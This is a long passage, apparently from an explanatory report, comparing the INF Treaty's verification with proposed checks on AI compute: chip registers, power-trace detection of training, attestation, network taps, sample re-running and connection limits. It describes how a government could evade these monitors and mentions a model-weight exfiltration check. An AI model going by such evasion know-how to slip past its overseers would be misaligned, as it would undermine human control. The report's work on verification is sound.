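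The United States had found the breach in time to respond, as the treaty's defenders had promised the Senate in 1988. Jim Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, said in 2017 that the violation gave Russia no "significant military advantage". The treaty collapsed anyway, because Washington could only tolerate the breach, build missiles of its own or leave, and none of these would bring Russia back into compliance unless Moscow wanted to return. Verification can reveal cheating, but it cannot by itself keep governments in a treaty. Better shared evidence might still have helped by persuading the allies before 2018 and making Russia's denials more embarrassing.

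### Nuclear arms control in 2026

NATO's defence ministers said in June 2019 that they did not intend to put new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe, and Gould (2021) reported in *NATO members set to say they won't deploy land-based nukes in Europe* that the allies were about to repeat the pledge. American intermediate-range weapons are nevertheless returning to Germany, where the Pershing IIs were once based. Rhein-Zeitung's *US-Raketen für Deutschland* (2026) reported in July that the German government wants them to deter Russia, and that NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, called this excellent news. The system, Typhon, can be mounted on trucks, which makes it as hard to count as the SS-20 was. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *US Placing Missiles in Europe to Cancel Strategic Stability Talks Prerequisites* (2026) that Russia's foreign ministry warned in September that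 such missiles in Europe, particularly in Norway, would remove the basis for talks. Loss and Westgaard (2026) write in *The Bear With The Bomb* that Russia had itself moved some nuclear warheads to Belarus in May.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arms, expired in February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without agreed numerical limits for the first time since 1972. Moscow had offered to keep the old limits for another year, but Trump did not respond, according to Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible N-policy at summit* (2026).

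*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Uppsala University, places this in a longer decline. It covers 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021. Governments concluded 17 with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Nearly 40 per cent of all the agreements have no oversight. These figures count new agreements, so they do not show how many older inspection systems still work, such as that of the Chemical Weapons Convention of the 1990s, which still has inspectors.

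The Uppsala researchers conclude that verification needs mutual trust at a time when both sides feel highly vulnerable. The INF Treaty fits the second condition better than the first. Reagan and Gorbachev accepted inspectors because their governments did not trust each other, and each could see the harm that undetected cheating might do. Both leaders wanted the agreement, and that shared wish is hard to find in 2026.

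Washington wants any new treaty to cover all Russian nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal, according to a summary in the Center for Global Security Research's *Annotated Bibliography* (2026). China has about 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, and Beijing says the two larger arsenals must shrink first. Oppenheimer and Ruiz (2026), in *A Reykjavik For Our Time*, point out that Washington once dismissed a similar complaint from Moscow about British and French weapons. Gorbachev removed that obstacle at Reykjavik by dropping his demand, but neither Trump nor Xi Jinping has yet dropped his.

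The Kremlin said in September that talks on a replacement for New START should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and did not mention a treaty. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with their declaration (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

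## Finding and counting AI chips

No treaty limits AI training, so any study of whether the INF Treaty's checks would work for AI has to start from proposals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one article by article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people, to cause human extinction if companies build it with today's methods. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent this, possibly for decades. Readers who think the danger is smaller can still learn from the draft, because it borrows many of its checks from arms control and gives specific numbers for them.

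The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, used about three times that much computation. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no approval. The draft would enforce these rules by requiring every group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s to sit in a declared, monitored facility. The H100 is a common AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

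### How many hidden chips would matter

In an AI agreement, the counterpart of a militarily significant breach would be a hidden stock of chips large enough for a banned training run:

chips needed = threshold in FLOP ÷ (operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice. The draft assumes 50 per cent and calls this realistic but optimistic. An H100 can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At half that speed, one chip would do about 3.8 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). Doing 10²⁴ operations in 90 days would therefore take about 260 chips, which would have cost about $8 million at 2025 prices.

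A determined cheater could manage with fewer than 260 chips. An H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so using them would cut the number to 130, as would using a chip with twice the speed. Spreading the run over a year would cut the number from 260 to about 64. But developers also use chips for experiments and failed runs, so a real secret programme would need more than the formula gives.

The answer also depends heavily on the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that four include bans, with thresholds from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. They estimate that a data centre uses about one kilowatt per H100.

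| Ban on runs above | H100s for a 90-day run | Power | H100s for an equally capable model three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 260 | 0.3 MW | 10 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,600 | 3 MW | 100 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 260,000 | 260 MW | 9,600 |

The last column accounts for training becoming more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a government that needed 260 chips today would need 87 next year, 29 the year after and 10 in the third year. Ten H100s are below the draft's limit of 16, so nobody would have to declare them. An agreement could keep lowering its thresholds, but they would eventually cover home computers.

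The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training, a measure its drafters say they are "not excited about". Efficiency can also improve in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed for training by a factor of about seven. A ban on research would be much harder to check than a limit on chips, because a few people with ordinary computers could do some of the research.

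### Registers and declared sites

Like the INF Treaty, which began with lists of missiles and bases, the draft begins with a register of chips. Within 120 days, each country would give a new international body the location, type and number of the chips in every cluster above the limit, with serial numbers where possible. It would update the register every 90 days, twice as often as the INF Treaty required. It would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips and wait for approval. Under the INF Treaty, countries reported a missile's movement only after the journey, because missiles had to move unobserved to survive an attack. Data centres do not move, so advance notice would be less of a burden on their owners.

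Filling in the register would be much harder than it was in 1987. The two governments owned their missiles and knew how many they had, but private companies own most AI chips and use them for ordinary business. Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock at 20.2 million chips, using figures from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of these to the companies that owned them. It had matched only 15 per cent of the stock to a particular facility, though it had not looked for small facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would still leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, enough for almost 4,000 clusters of 260.

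A government would have to find the chips in its own country before it could declare them. It could require owners to report them, collect sales records from Nvidia and the companies that build servers, and interview the technicians who install cooling equipment. The draft also suggests paying people to hand chips over. The other side would then have to believe that the search had been honest and thorough. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips.

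The draft copies the INF Treaty's rule that restricted items must stay at listed places, but it lets people keep up to 16 H100s anywhere. This loses some of the advantage of a total ban, because a photograph of one H100 in an office would not prove a violation. A cheater could spread 260 chips over 17 addresses and connect them. The draft would treat them as a single illegal cluster if they worked together, but inspectors would first have to discover the connection.

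Large data centres could stay in place under their present owners, with monitors inside. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to larger sites and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. In the United States, the government might have to compensate owners if it took their property. Armies and intelligence agencies also run data centres, which under the draft would have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors.

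The demand for locations has precedents. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based, and that nearly all countries declare their nuclear power facilities to inspectors. The rules for nuclear power are a closer parallel to AI chips than the INF Treaty is. Countries without nuclear weapons may hold uranium for electricity, but they must account for it so inspectors can check that none has gone into bombs. No international register of AI chips existed by late 2026.

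### Counting the chips and coming back

Checking a register against the chips on the racks would need little new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that governments could set up a register and start physical counts in less than a year. Inspectors would visit declared data centres, look for a random sample of the listed chips, and install cameras to check that nobody removed any later. Guards or sensors at the exits would do the job that portal monitoring did at Votkinsk.

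Sampling would work quite well. If a company declared 10,000 chips at a site and had secretly moved 260 elsewhere, inspectors who checked 100 at random would have about a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If 260 were missing from a site with 100,000 chips, they would have to check about 1,000 for the same chance. Data centres also replace broken chips all the time, which would give a cheater an excuse for missing ones. The draft therefore counts a broken chip as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction, much as the INF Treaty required inspectors to watch missiles being burned.

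Inspectors would have more trouble checking whether a chip was what it seemed. The American teams recognised Soviet missiles with a tape measure, but a tampered chip may look normal from the outside. A correct count also does not show what the chips have been computing.

To find hidden chips, the draft provides for "challenge inspections" of suspected sites. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and until then officials from another country could watch it and search departing vehicles. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year, the same limit as in the INF Treaty's first three years. INF inspectors could go only to listed sites, so the draft would require access that Washington and Moscow refused each other in 1987.

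It also weakens this right considerably. A challenge inspection would need unanimous agreement from the Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, whereas INF hosts could not refuse a short-notice inspection. A refusal would look suspicious, but it would leave unresolved the suspicions that inspections are supposed to settle.

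Twenty visits would also be far too few to search a country at random. Koopmanschap and Barten use an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts, roughly what 100 H100s need. Even if a country had only 1,000 candidate buildings, inspectors would reach 2 per cent of them in a year. They would depend on intelligence agencies and informants to tell them where to go, and the draft offers asylum to people who report violations.

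The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites. According to Baker, its original agreements concentrated on facilities that governments had declared. Iraq came close to making nuclear weapons in buildings next to some of its declared facilities, and the agency found out only after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991. The agency then obtained broader rights to look for undeclared sites in countries that agreed to grant them.

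Baker found no known major failure in the strongest verification system for each kind of nuclear treaty, and he includes the INF system among these. This is encouraging, but it is hard to judge how much the INF inspectors contributed to this record. Russia's 9M729 missile appeared after their inspections had ended, and American intelligence found it.

### At the factory gate

The chip industry looks well suited to portal monitoring. Scher and Thiergart report that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Three companies make nearly all the specialised memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A secret factory would be very hard to build without those machines.

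The draft cites the INF Treaty's factory monitoring as a precedent. Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory through packaging, testing and assembly to a declared data centre. Factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the Executive Council could limit total production so that nobody built up a stockpile before leaving the agreement.

Missiles could leave the Votkinsk factory only in large railway wagons, so inspectors could ignore everything smaller. An AI chip fits in a pocket, and the factory that makes it may also make phone processors. Experts can recognise an AI chip by examining its large memory and specialised circuits, but inspectors could not open every box. They would have to rely mostly on records of each chip's movement from one company to the next.

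Those records can be wrong even when the count at the gate is right. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. If so, the chips did not have to be smuggled out, because TSMC sold them to buyers who hid whom they worked for. Chips can also be smuggled after they are sold. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for tighter controls, cites an estimate that 140,000 advanced chips were diverted to China in 2024. If they were all as fast as an H100, they could do more than 500 of the 90-day runs in the table's first row.

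China's government has no reason to stop such deals for the sake of American export controls, but under a treaty it would be promising to stop them. But both it and the US government would have to police their own companies.

Politics would also make the gate harder to set up. The United States and the Soviet Union could bargain over Votkinsk and Magna as equals, but the most important chip factories are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and which could not easily sign the treaty. The IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities even though Taiwan does not belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues suggest copying that arrangement. China's growing chip industry would need monitors too.

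If monitoring of new chips worked, governments would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years, so a hidden stock would shrink, much as Nitze expected hidden SS-20s to become unreliable. But the number of operations needed to train a model of a given quality could also fall. If half the hidden chips failed in three years while the operations needed fell by a factor of 27, the surviving half could train more such models than the whole stock could have trained at the start. Nitze's argument would therefore hold for chips only if the ban on research also worked.

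### Chips that report their location

American engineers once considered fitting microchips to missiles, but AI chips would need no such addition because they are computers and could answer inspectors' queries themselves. A server at a known place would send the chip a message and time its reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds would show that the chip was within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but not closer. Using several servers in different places could narrow down the chip's location.

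Each chip would sign its answer with a secret key stored inside it, to show which chip is replying. Someone who extracted the key could put it in another device and have that device answer from an approved location. Scher and Thiergart think current chips probably could not protect their keys from a well-equipped government, and estimate that such a system is two to four years away. Another design puts a small, secure processor beside the AI chip in a box that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. Engineers might develop that in one or two years and need another year to produce and fit it. They would need access to the chips to fit the boxes, so this method could not find chips that were already hidden.

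Tracking AI chips has gone further as an American export control than as a treaty. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated location checks based on reply times using H100s. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to check where exported AI chips are. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called its tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but its representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that they never put this in writing. In mid-November Congress was still considering the bill as part of its annual defence legislation.

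The bill might not lead to location signals, because the version a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including "periodic on-site audits" (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Rehman objects that a company could move chips before a predictable visit, and wants random or very short-notice inspections, which the INF Treaty already had.

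The larger difference from the INF Treaty is that the bill covers only chips that leave the United States. It would help Washington learn where customers keep them, but Beijing would learn nothing about chips in American data centres. The bill could still help a later treaty by paying for technology that both governments might adopt, although each would want to be sure that the other had not built in a way around it.

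### Looking for what nobody declared

Roofs hide chips from satellites as they hid missiles, but cooling equipment and power lines reveal the largest data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how these signs become less distinctive as the site gets smaller. A centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs a row of cooling towers or large chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Such equipment is unusual, since only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. With 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

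In one test, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images recognised every centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better than a program that one researcher published. Even so, the 260 chips needed for a run at the draft's limit would use only about a fortieth of 10 megawatts.

Electricity records would also help find large data centres but not small ones. A steady load of 10 megawatts is noticeable, but aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have one too. The draft suggests sending inspectors into every smelter to check that none is a secret data centre, which seems feasible. At a quarter of a megawatt, there would be far too many ordinary businesses to visit. A government could also keep a site out of the records by generating its own power.

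In 90 days, a site with 10,000 H100s could do about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Satellites would therefore be a strong check on a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP and almost useless for one at 10²⁴. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that a government trying to hide chips could perhaps conceal between 10,000 and 100,000, but even 100,000 would fall short of 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. A ban at 10²⁷ would be easier to verify but would allow much more capable models. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. Governments would have to weigh uncertainty about detecting violations against uncertainty about which models are dangerous.

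Scher and Thiergart concluded that governments should mainly track chips instead of searching for data centres. One reason is that developers are learning to spread a training run over several sites, so no single building would need to be large. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of their work repeats the recommendation and says in-person inspections could start almost immediately.

### Whose inspectors?

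Under the INF Treaty the two governments inspected each other, which is normal for treaties between two countries, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. The paper analyses 99 verification measures from 33 treaties in an Uppsala University database. In two-country treaties the parties used their own inspectors 95 per cent of the time, whereas in treaties with more members an international organisation supplied the inspectors in 47 per cent of cases.

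Organisations such as the IAEA, which keeps cameras running at nuclear sites between visits, used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors from the treaty parties. This monitoring includes cameras, seals and sensors that send back data. Organisations may have more use for it because they mostly watch facilities that stay open for decades, whereas INF teams were largely checking that bases had closed. AI data centres resemble nuclear plants in this respect. The researchers propose that an AI treaty rely first on continuous monitoring of power, chip exports and cloud services, with inspectors sent when something looks wrong. They also want unusual readings to trigger inspections automatically, since governments rarely accuse a country that has a powerful ally. Installing the equipment would probably be slow, judging by the long delay over the X-ray machine at Votkinsk.

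Wan, Miars and colleagues, another Uppsala team, tried to measure how demanding different inspection systems were. *Trust but Quantify* scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six features, giving most weight to the number of checks and the depth of inspectors' access. START I scored highest, at 58.69, followed by its successor New START at 56.84 and the INF Treaty at 53.74. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, scored 18.82. The researchers chose the weights and let users change them, so the five-point gap between START I and the INF Treaty means little. The much larger gap between the INF Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention would be hard to remove by adjusting the weights.

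They attribute the high scores mainly to the balance between Washington and Moscow, which had equal reason to demand checks and equal means to carry them out. Treaties with many members had weaker checks even when the weapons were just as dangerous. They therefore expect an AI agreement to rely more on reports and triggered inspections than on deep access.

The draft agreement tries to combine the two models. An international body would keep the register and coordinate the monitors, but it would have to pass everything it learned to the United States and China. Each of them would also run its own checks. This would give both countries the kind of assurance that the United States and the Soviet Union had under the INF Treaty. Other members would have to trust the international body or the two powers.

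Baker recommends starting with a limited system whose rules allow governments to strengthen it later. All the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones, and the INF inspections came before the inspections of long-range missiles under START. He estimates that if the rules covered only very large training runs, inspecting chips would cost about as much as governments already accept for nuclear material, or less. His estimate also depends on engineers finding ways to check chips without exposing their owners' data.

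Staff might be harder to find than funding. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Working out what the chips had been doing would probably take such engineers, though counting the chips would not.

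## Checking what was computed and which model was tested

American inspectors at Votkinsk could tell a banned missile from a permitted one because the two had stages of different lengths. An AI chip looks the same whether it is training a new model or running an existing one to answer customers' questions, which is called inference, and it can switch between the two within seconds. An agreement that banned large training runs would normally allow inference.

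The closest precedent is the SS-25, a lawful missile that travelled in nearly the same canister as the banned SS-20. The two governments agreed to tell the missiles apart by measuring their neutrons, from which inspectors learned little else. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite this case and argue that AI has no equivalent, because no physical measurement can show in advance that a system will do harm. They are right about harm, but experiments in 2026 came close to answering a narrower question by measurement, which is whether a chip is training.

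### Reading the power cable

Chips draw current in a different pattern when they train models. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the supply cable of one Nvidia H200, a newer chip than the H100, and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. A program that had learned only the pattern of the permitted work, which was inference and idling, flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches of training, even when Kimpson disguised them in any of five ways. It also caught all 188 bursts of training that Kimpson mixed into ordinary inference, typically within three seconds.

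Earlier researchers had given their programs examples of both training and inference. According to Kimpson, those programs were right 97 or 98 per cent of the time, but detection fell to as little as 43 per cent for some disguises they had not seen. Kimpson's method avoids this problem because a cheater has to imitate the declared work exactly, not just avoid looking like training.

The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is a good result for one chip, but at the same rate a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would need a quick way to check an alarm, as the INF inspectors did when they had a suspicious canister opened.

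The method also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson added a little training to that recording, the monitor missed hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. The INF inspectors also relied on a reference for their neutron readings, but they could choose a canister at random and look inside.

Kimpson tested one chip running a very small model. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) applied a statistical test to readings from a power meter outside the chips and caught most hidden training runs within a day. The best disguise the researchers found escaped detection about one time in seven after a day, but needed 93 per cent more computation to produce an equally good model. A cheater who would otherwise need 260 hidden H100s would therefore need about 500.

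A power meter might also show how much computing a site has done, whatever the purpose, because every operation uses energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) treats this as an open question. Metering power is the least intrusive of the proposed checks because the inspector learns nothing about the model or its data.

### Asking the chip

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about what it is or what it has run. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The processor keeps a protected area of memory that even the machine's owner cannot read. When a program loads there, the processor computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the program changes and cannot be used to reconstruct it. The inspector sends a random number so that the owner cannot reuse an old answer. The processor signs the hash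 and the number with a built-in key, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records.

The inspector learns that an approved program is running, while the model and data stay encrypted. Many processors and some AI chips already have this feature, so the direct cost can be low. But *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, reports that it isn't practical yet for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Participants also discussed how little protection it gives against an attacker who can take the hardware apart, which a government would have plenty of time to do in its own data centres.

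The signature can be trusted only if the company that made the chip can be. China would have to believe that Nvidia had not built anything into its chips for American intelligence, and the United States would have the same doubts about Huawei. Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that nuclear researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival governments could both trust, and have managed only very simple devices. Cankaya advises the field to stop trying to achieve this with AI chips.

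### Recording the traffic and re-running a sample

*The Life of a Token* (2026) explains that chips constantly exchange data during training, and that this takes up a large share of the total time. Devices called network taps could record these exchanges, but the links between chips are so fast that they are expensive to tap, and any delay slows training.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would put the taps where data enters and leaves the building, as a form of portal monitoring for data. A company could still run a secret computation inside, but it would have trouble getting the results out.

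In their design, a device hashes all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspector, while the operator keeps the original data. A glass splitter, which has no electronics to tamper with, gives the operator a copy of everything the inspector receives, so the operator can confirm that no secrets are leaking. Later the inspector picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator has to produce data that match them.

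The inspector can then have that sample of the work run again. In Cankaya's overview this happens in a sealed room inside the operator's own data centre:

1. The operator brings in the requested data, the model and a record of how the computation ran.
2. Two computers, one trusted by each side, check that the data match the hashes.
3. Each computer repeats the computation and compares the result with the original.
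4. If the two computers agree, a short verdict leaves the room, and both sides receive the same copy.

An operator that cannot produce matching data fails the check. If the repeated computation gives a different answer, the record may be false or something may have broken, and the two governments would have to investigate. Cankaya warns that a cheater could blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but that treating every malfunction as cheating would soon wreck the agreement. The INF Treaty left such cases to the Special Verification Commission.

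Random checks work better on data than they did on missile bases, where a fixed number of visits had to cover every listed site. With records, the chance of finding a false one depends on the number of checks and the share of records that are false, and hardly at all on the size of the data centre. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. A training run at the limit in MIRI's draft agreement would use about 2.6 per cent of the capacity of a site with 10,000 H100s over 90 days. If the operator disguised the run as other work by falsifying 2.6 per cent of its records, about 115 checks would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing it.

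Repeating a computation does not always give exactly the same answer, because chips round numbers, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Inspectors could accept near matches, but then a cheater could hide something in the difference. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a check that allowed for these differences and still cut the information a thief could smuggle out in a model's answers to less than 0.5 per cent of the maximum. In the paper's example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) then showed that software can predict the rounding exactly, even without the same type of chip. If this works at scale, inspectors could demand a perfect match, which is far more precision than the neutron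 readings needed.

Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, and that the parts would cost less than the engineers' time. They had not tested the complete design on real hardware when they published it.

Most of this work concerns inference. Re-running part of a training run needs far more computing power, because it means starting from a saved copy of the partly trained model and repeating the steps up to the next saved copy. Scher and Thiergart expected inspectors to do this in a data centre that both sides trusted, and called that "a tall order".

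### Limiting the connections

Inspectors would have less to check if the chips could not work together on a large training run. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The slow connections would be fast enough for text to and from customers, but too slow for the data that groups must exchange during training.

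Groups of chips must send far more data to train a model than to serve customers. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, and in the simplest kind of training each group sends about that much after every step. According to Cankaya and colleagues, a chip serving customers might produce 2,000 tokens, or fragments of words, a second, and sending each one takes about 200 bytes. A group of 128 chips would therefore need about 51 megabytes a second. At that speed, one exchange of 200 gigabytes would take more than an hour, and the groups could complete only about 2,000 steps in 90 days, far fewer than a large training run needs. However, developers are finding ways to train with fewer exchanges.

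The inspector would check the cables and switches without learning anything about the work. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment, plus guards or cameras to stop anyone from adding a cable. Soviet crews did something similar when they sawed the ends off SS-20 launcher trucks before putting them to other uses.

The size of the groups is a harder problem. A group of 128 H100s working alone would need about 500 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so the method would suit a ban at that level very well. But the same group could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, in six months. A group of 16 would need four years, but its memory of about 1.3 terabytes would be too small to run the largest models, so limiting groups to that size would block some of the work the agreement was supposed to permit.

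| Method | What the inspector learns | What stays secret | Cost | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power readings | Whether the current fits the declared work | Model, data and code | Sensors and reference recordings | Experiments, one of them on a single chip |
| Attestation | Which program and model the chip has loaded | Weights and data | Low on chips that have the feature; others may need replacing | Works for smaller models; weak against governments |
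| Traffic recording | Hashes of the traffic | The traffic itself | A few months' work for a demonstration | Detailed designs and a first pilot |
| Re-running a sample | Whether the sample matches the declaration | Everything except the verdict | Target below 10 per cent of the hardware | Pilot for inference; research for training |
| Connection limits | How fast groups of chips can exchange data | All the work | Small changes to equipment, plus guarding | Feasible with existing technology, by one estimate |

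Proposals for AI agreements include these methods less often than ordinary visits by inspectors. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors, five include connection limits, four include checks by the chip, and three include re-running declared work.

### How much a rule requires inspectors to see

The method depends on the rule. A ban on training at a particular site might need only a power meter and some random checks. Cankaya thinks governments will want more detailed rules, such as requiring approval for every model before anyone uses it, or forbidding the use of approved models for fraud or for help with weapons. Measuring total computation gives very little evidence of whether a company is keeping such rules. To enforce a ban on fraud or weapons help, a person or a machine has to read customers' requests and the model's replies.

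INF inspectors faced a milder version of this problem. They had to keep what they saw secret, but they would still remember it. Lawfare argues that software is a better inspector in this respect, because both sides can read its code in advance and confirm that it will keep only what it needs. OpenMined, a non-profit, has demonstrated this kind of mutual inspection with the AI company Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute.

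This argument is sound for the code, but both sides also have to trust the machine that runs it. Cankaya therefore puts two computers in the sealed room, so that neither side has to rely on the other's. This should protect secrets better than a human visitor would, but it would also be more complicated than anything the INF inspectors used, and the two sides had trouble agreeing on even one X-ray machine under that treaty.

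### Six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines most of these methods in a plan with six layers. The first is security features inside the chips, such as attestation, and the second is network taps. The third is sensors, such as power meters, together with re-running samples of the declared work. The other three rely on people, through programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

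Re-running samples can expose a false record, but not work that the operator never recorded. The third layer therefore uses sensors to estimate how much computing the site did in total. If the declared work does not add up to that estimate, inspectors know that something is missing.

Baker and colleagues want several layers because each has a different weakness. Chip features depend on the manufacturer, and whistleblowers depend on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are. Taps and sensors could work on chips whose own security is poor. Each layer, once fully built, should be able to verify compliance on its own, so a government that defeated one would still have to defeat five more. If each layer had an even chance of catching a violation and the layers were fully independent, the six together would catch it about 98 per cent of the time.

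The layers would not be fully independent, and Baker and colleagues call them only "largely independent". Taps and sensors both need secure places to analyse the data, and a government that could frighten its engineers into silence would weaken both the whistleblower programmes and the interviews. The calculation therefore gives an upper limit, but the argument still holds, because bribing an engineer to keep quiet would not change a power meter's readings.

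The plan by Baker and colleagues covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The 260-chip run that MIRI's draft would ban is well below that size. Baker and colleagues also warn that their system could expose sensitive information and concentrate power in the hands of whoever ran it, and they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

The human layers could start soonest, because they need no new technology. Ordinary visits could start just as soon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as deployable now, though they take a lot of labour and do not provide continuous monitoring. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could evade the technical layers until researchers make much more progress.

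A small group of engineers has begun some of that work, as Perrigo (2026) reported in August in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*. One of their companies, Amodo, also hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers and lets a government-funded team try to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes.

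More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government in July to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a blog post from 1 December, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, pointed out that if governments agreed to a pause before the tools were ready, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a shutdown as reliable. They think the main benefit of better checks is that permitted work could continue, which would make an agreement easier for governments to accept.

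### Is this the model that the evaluators tested?

Some agreements might limit what a model can do instead of how much computation went into it. Governments would then rely on evaluations, which test a model's abilities or behaviour, and would need to know that the results were genuine. A company could test a cautious version and release a different one, or report a false score.

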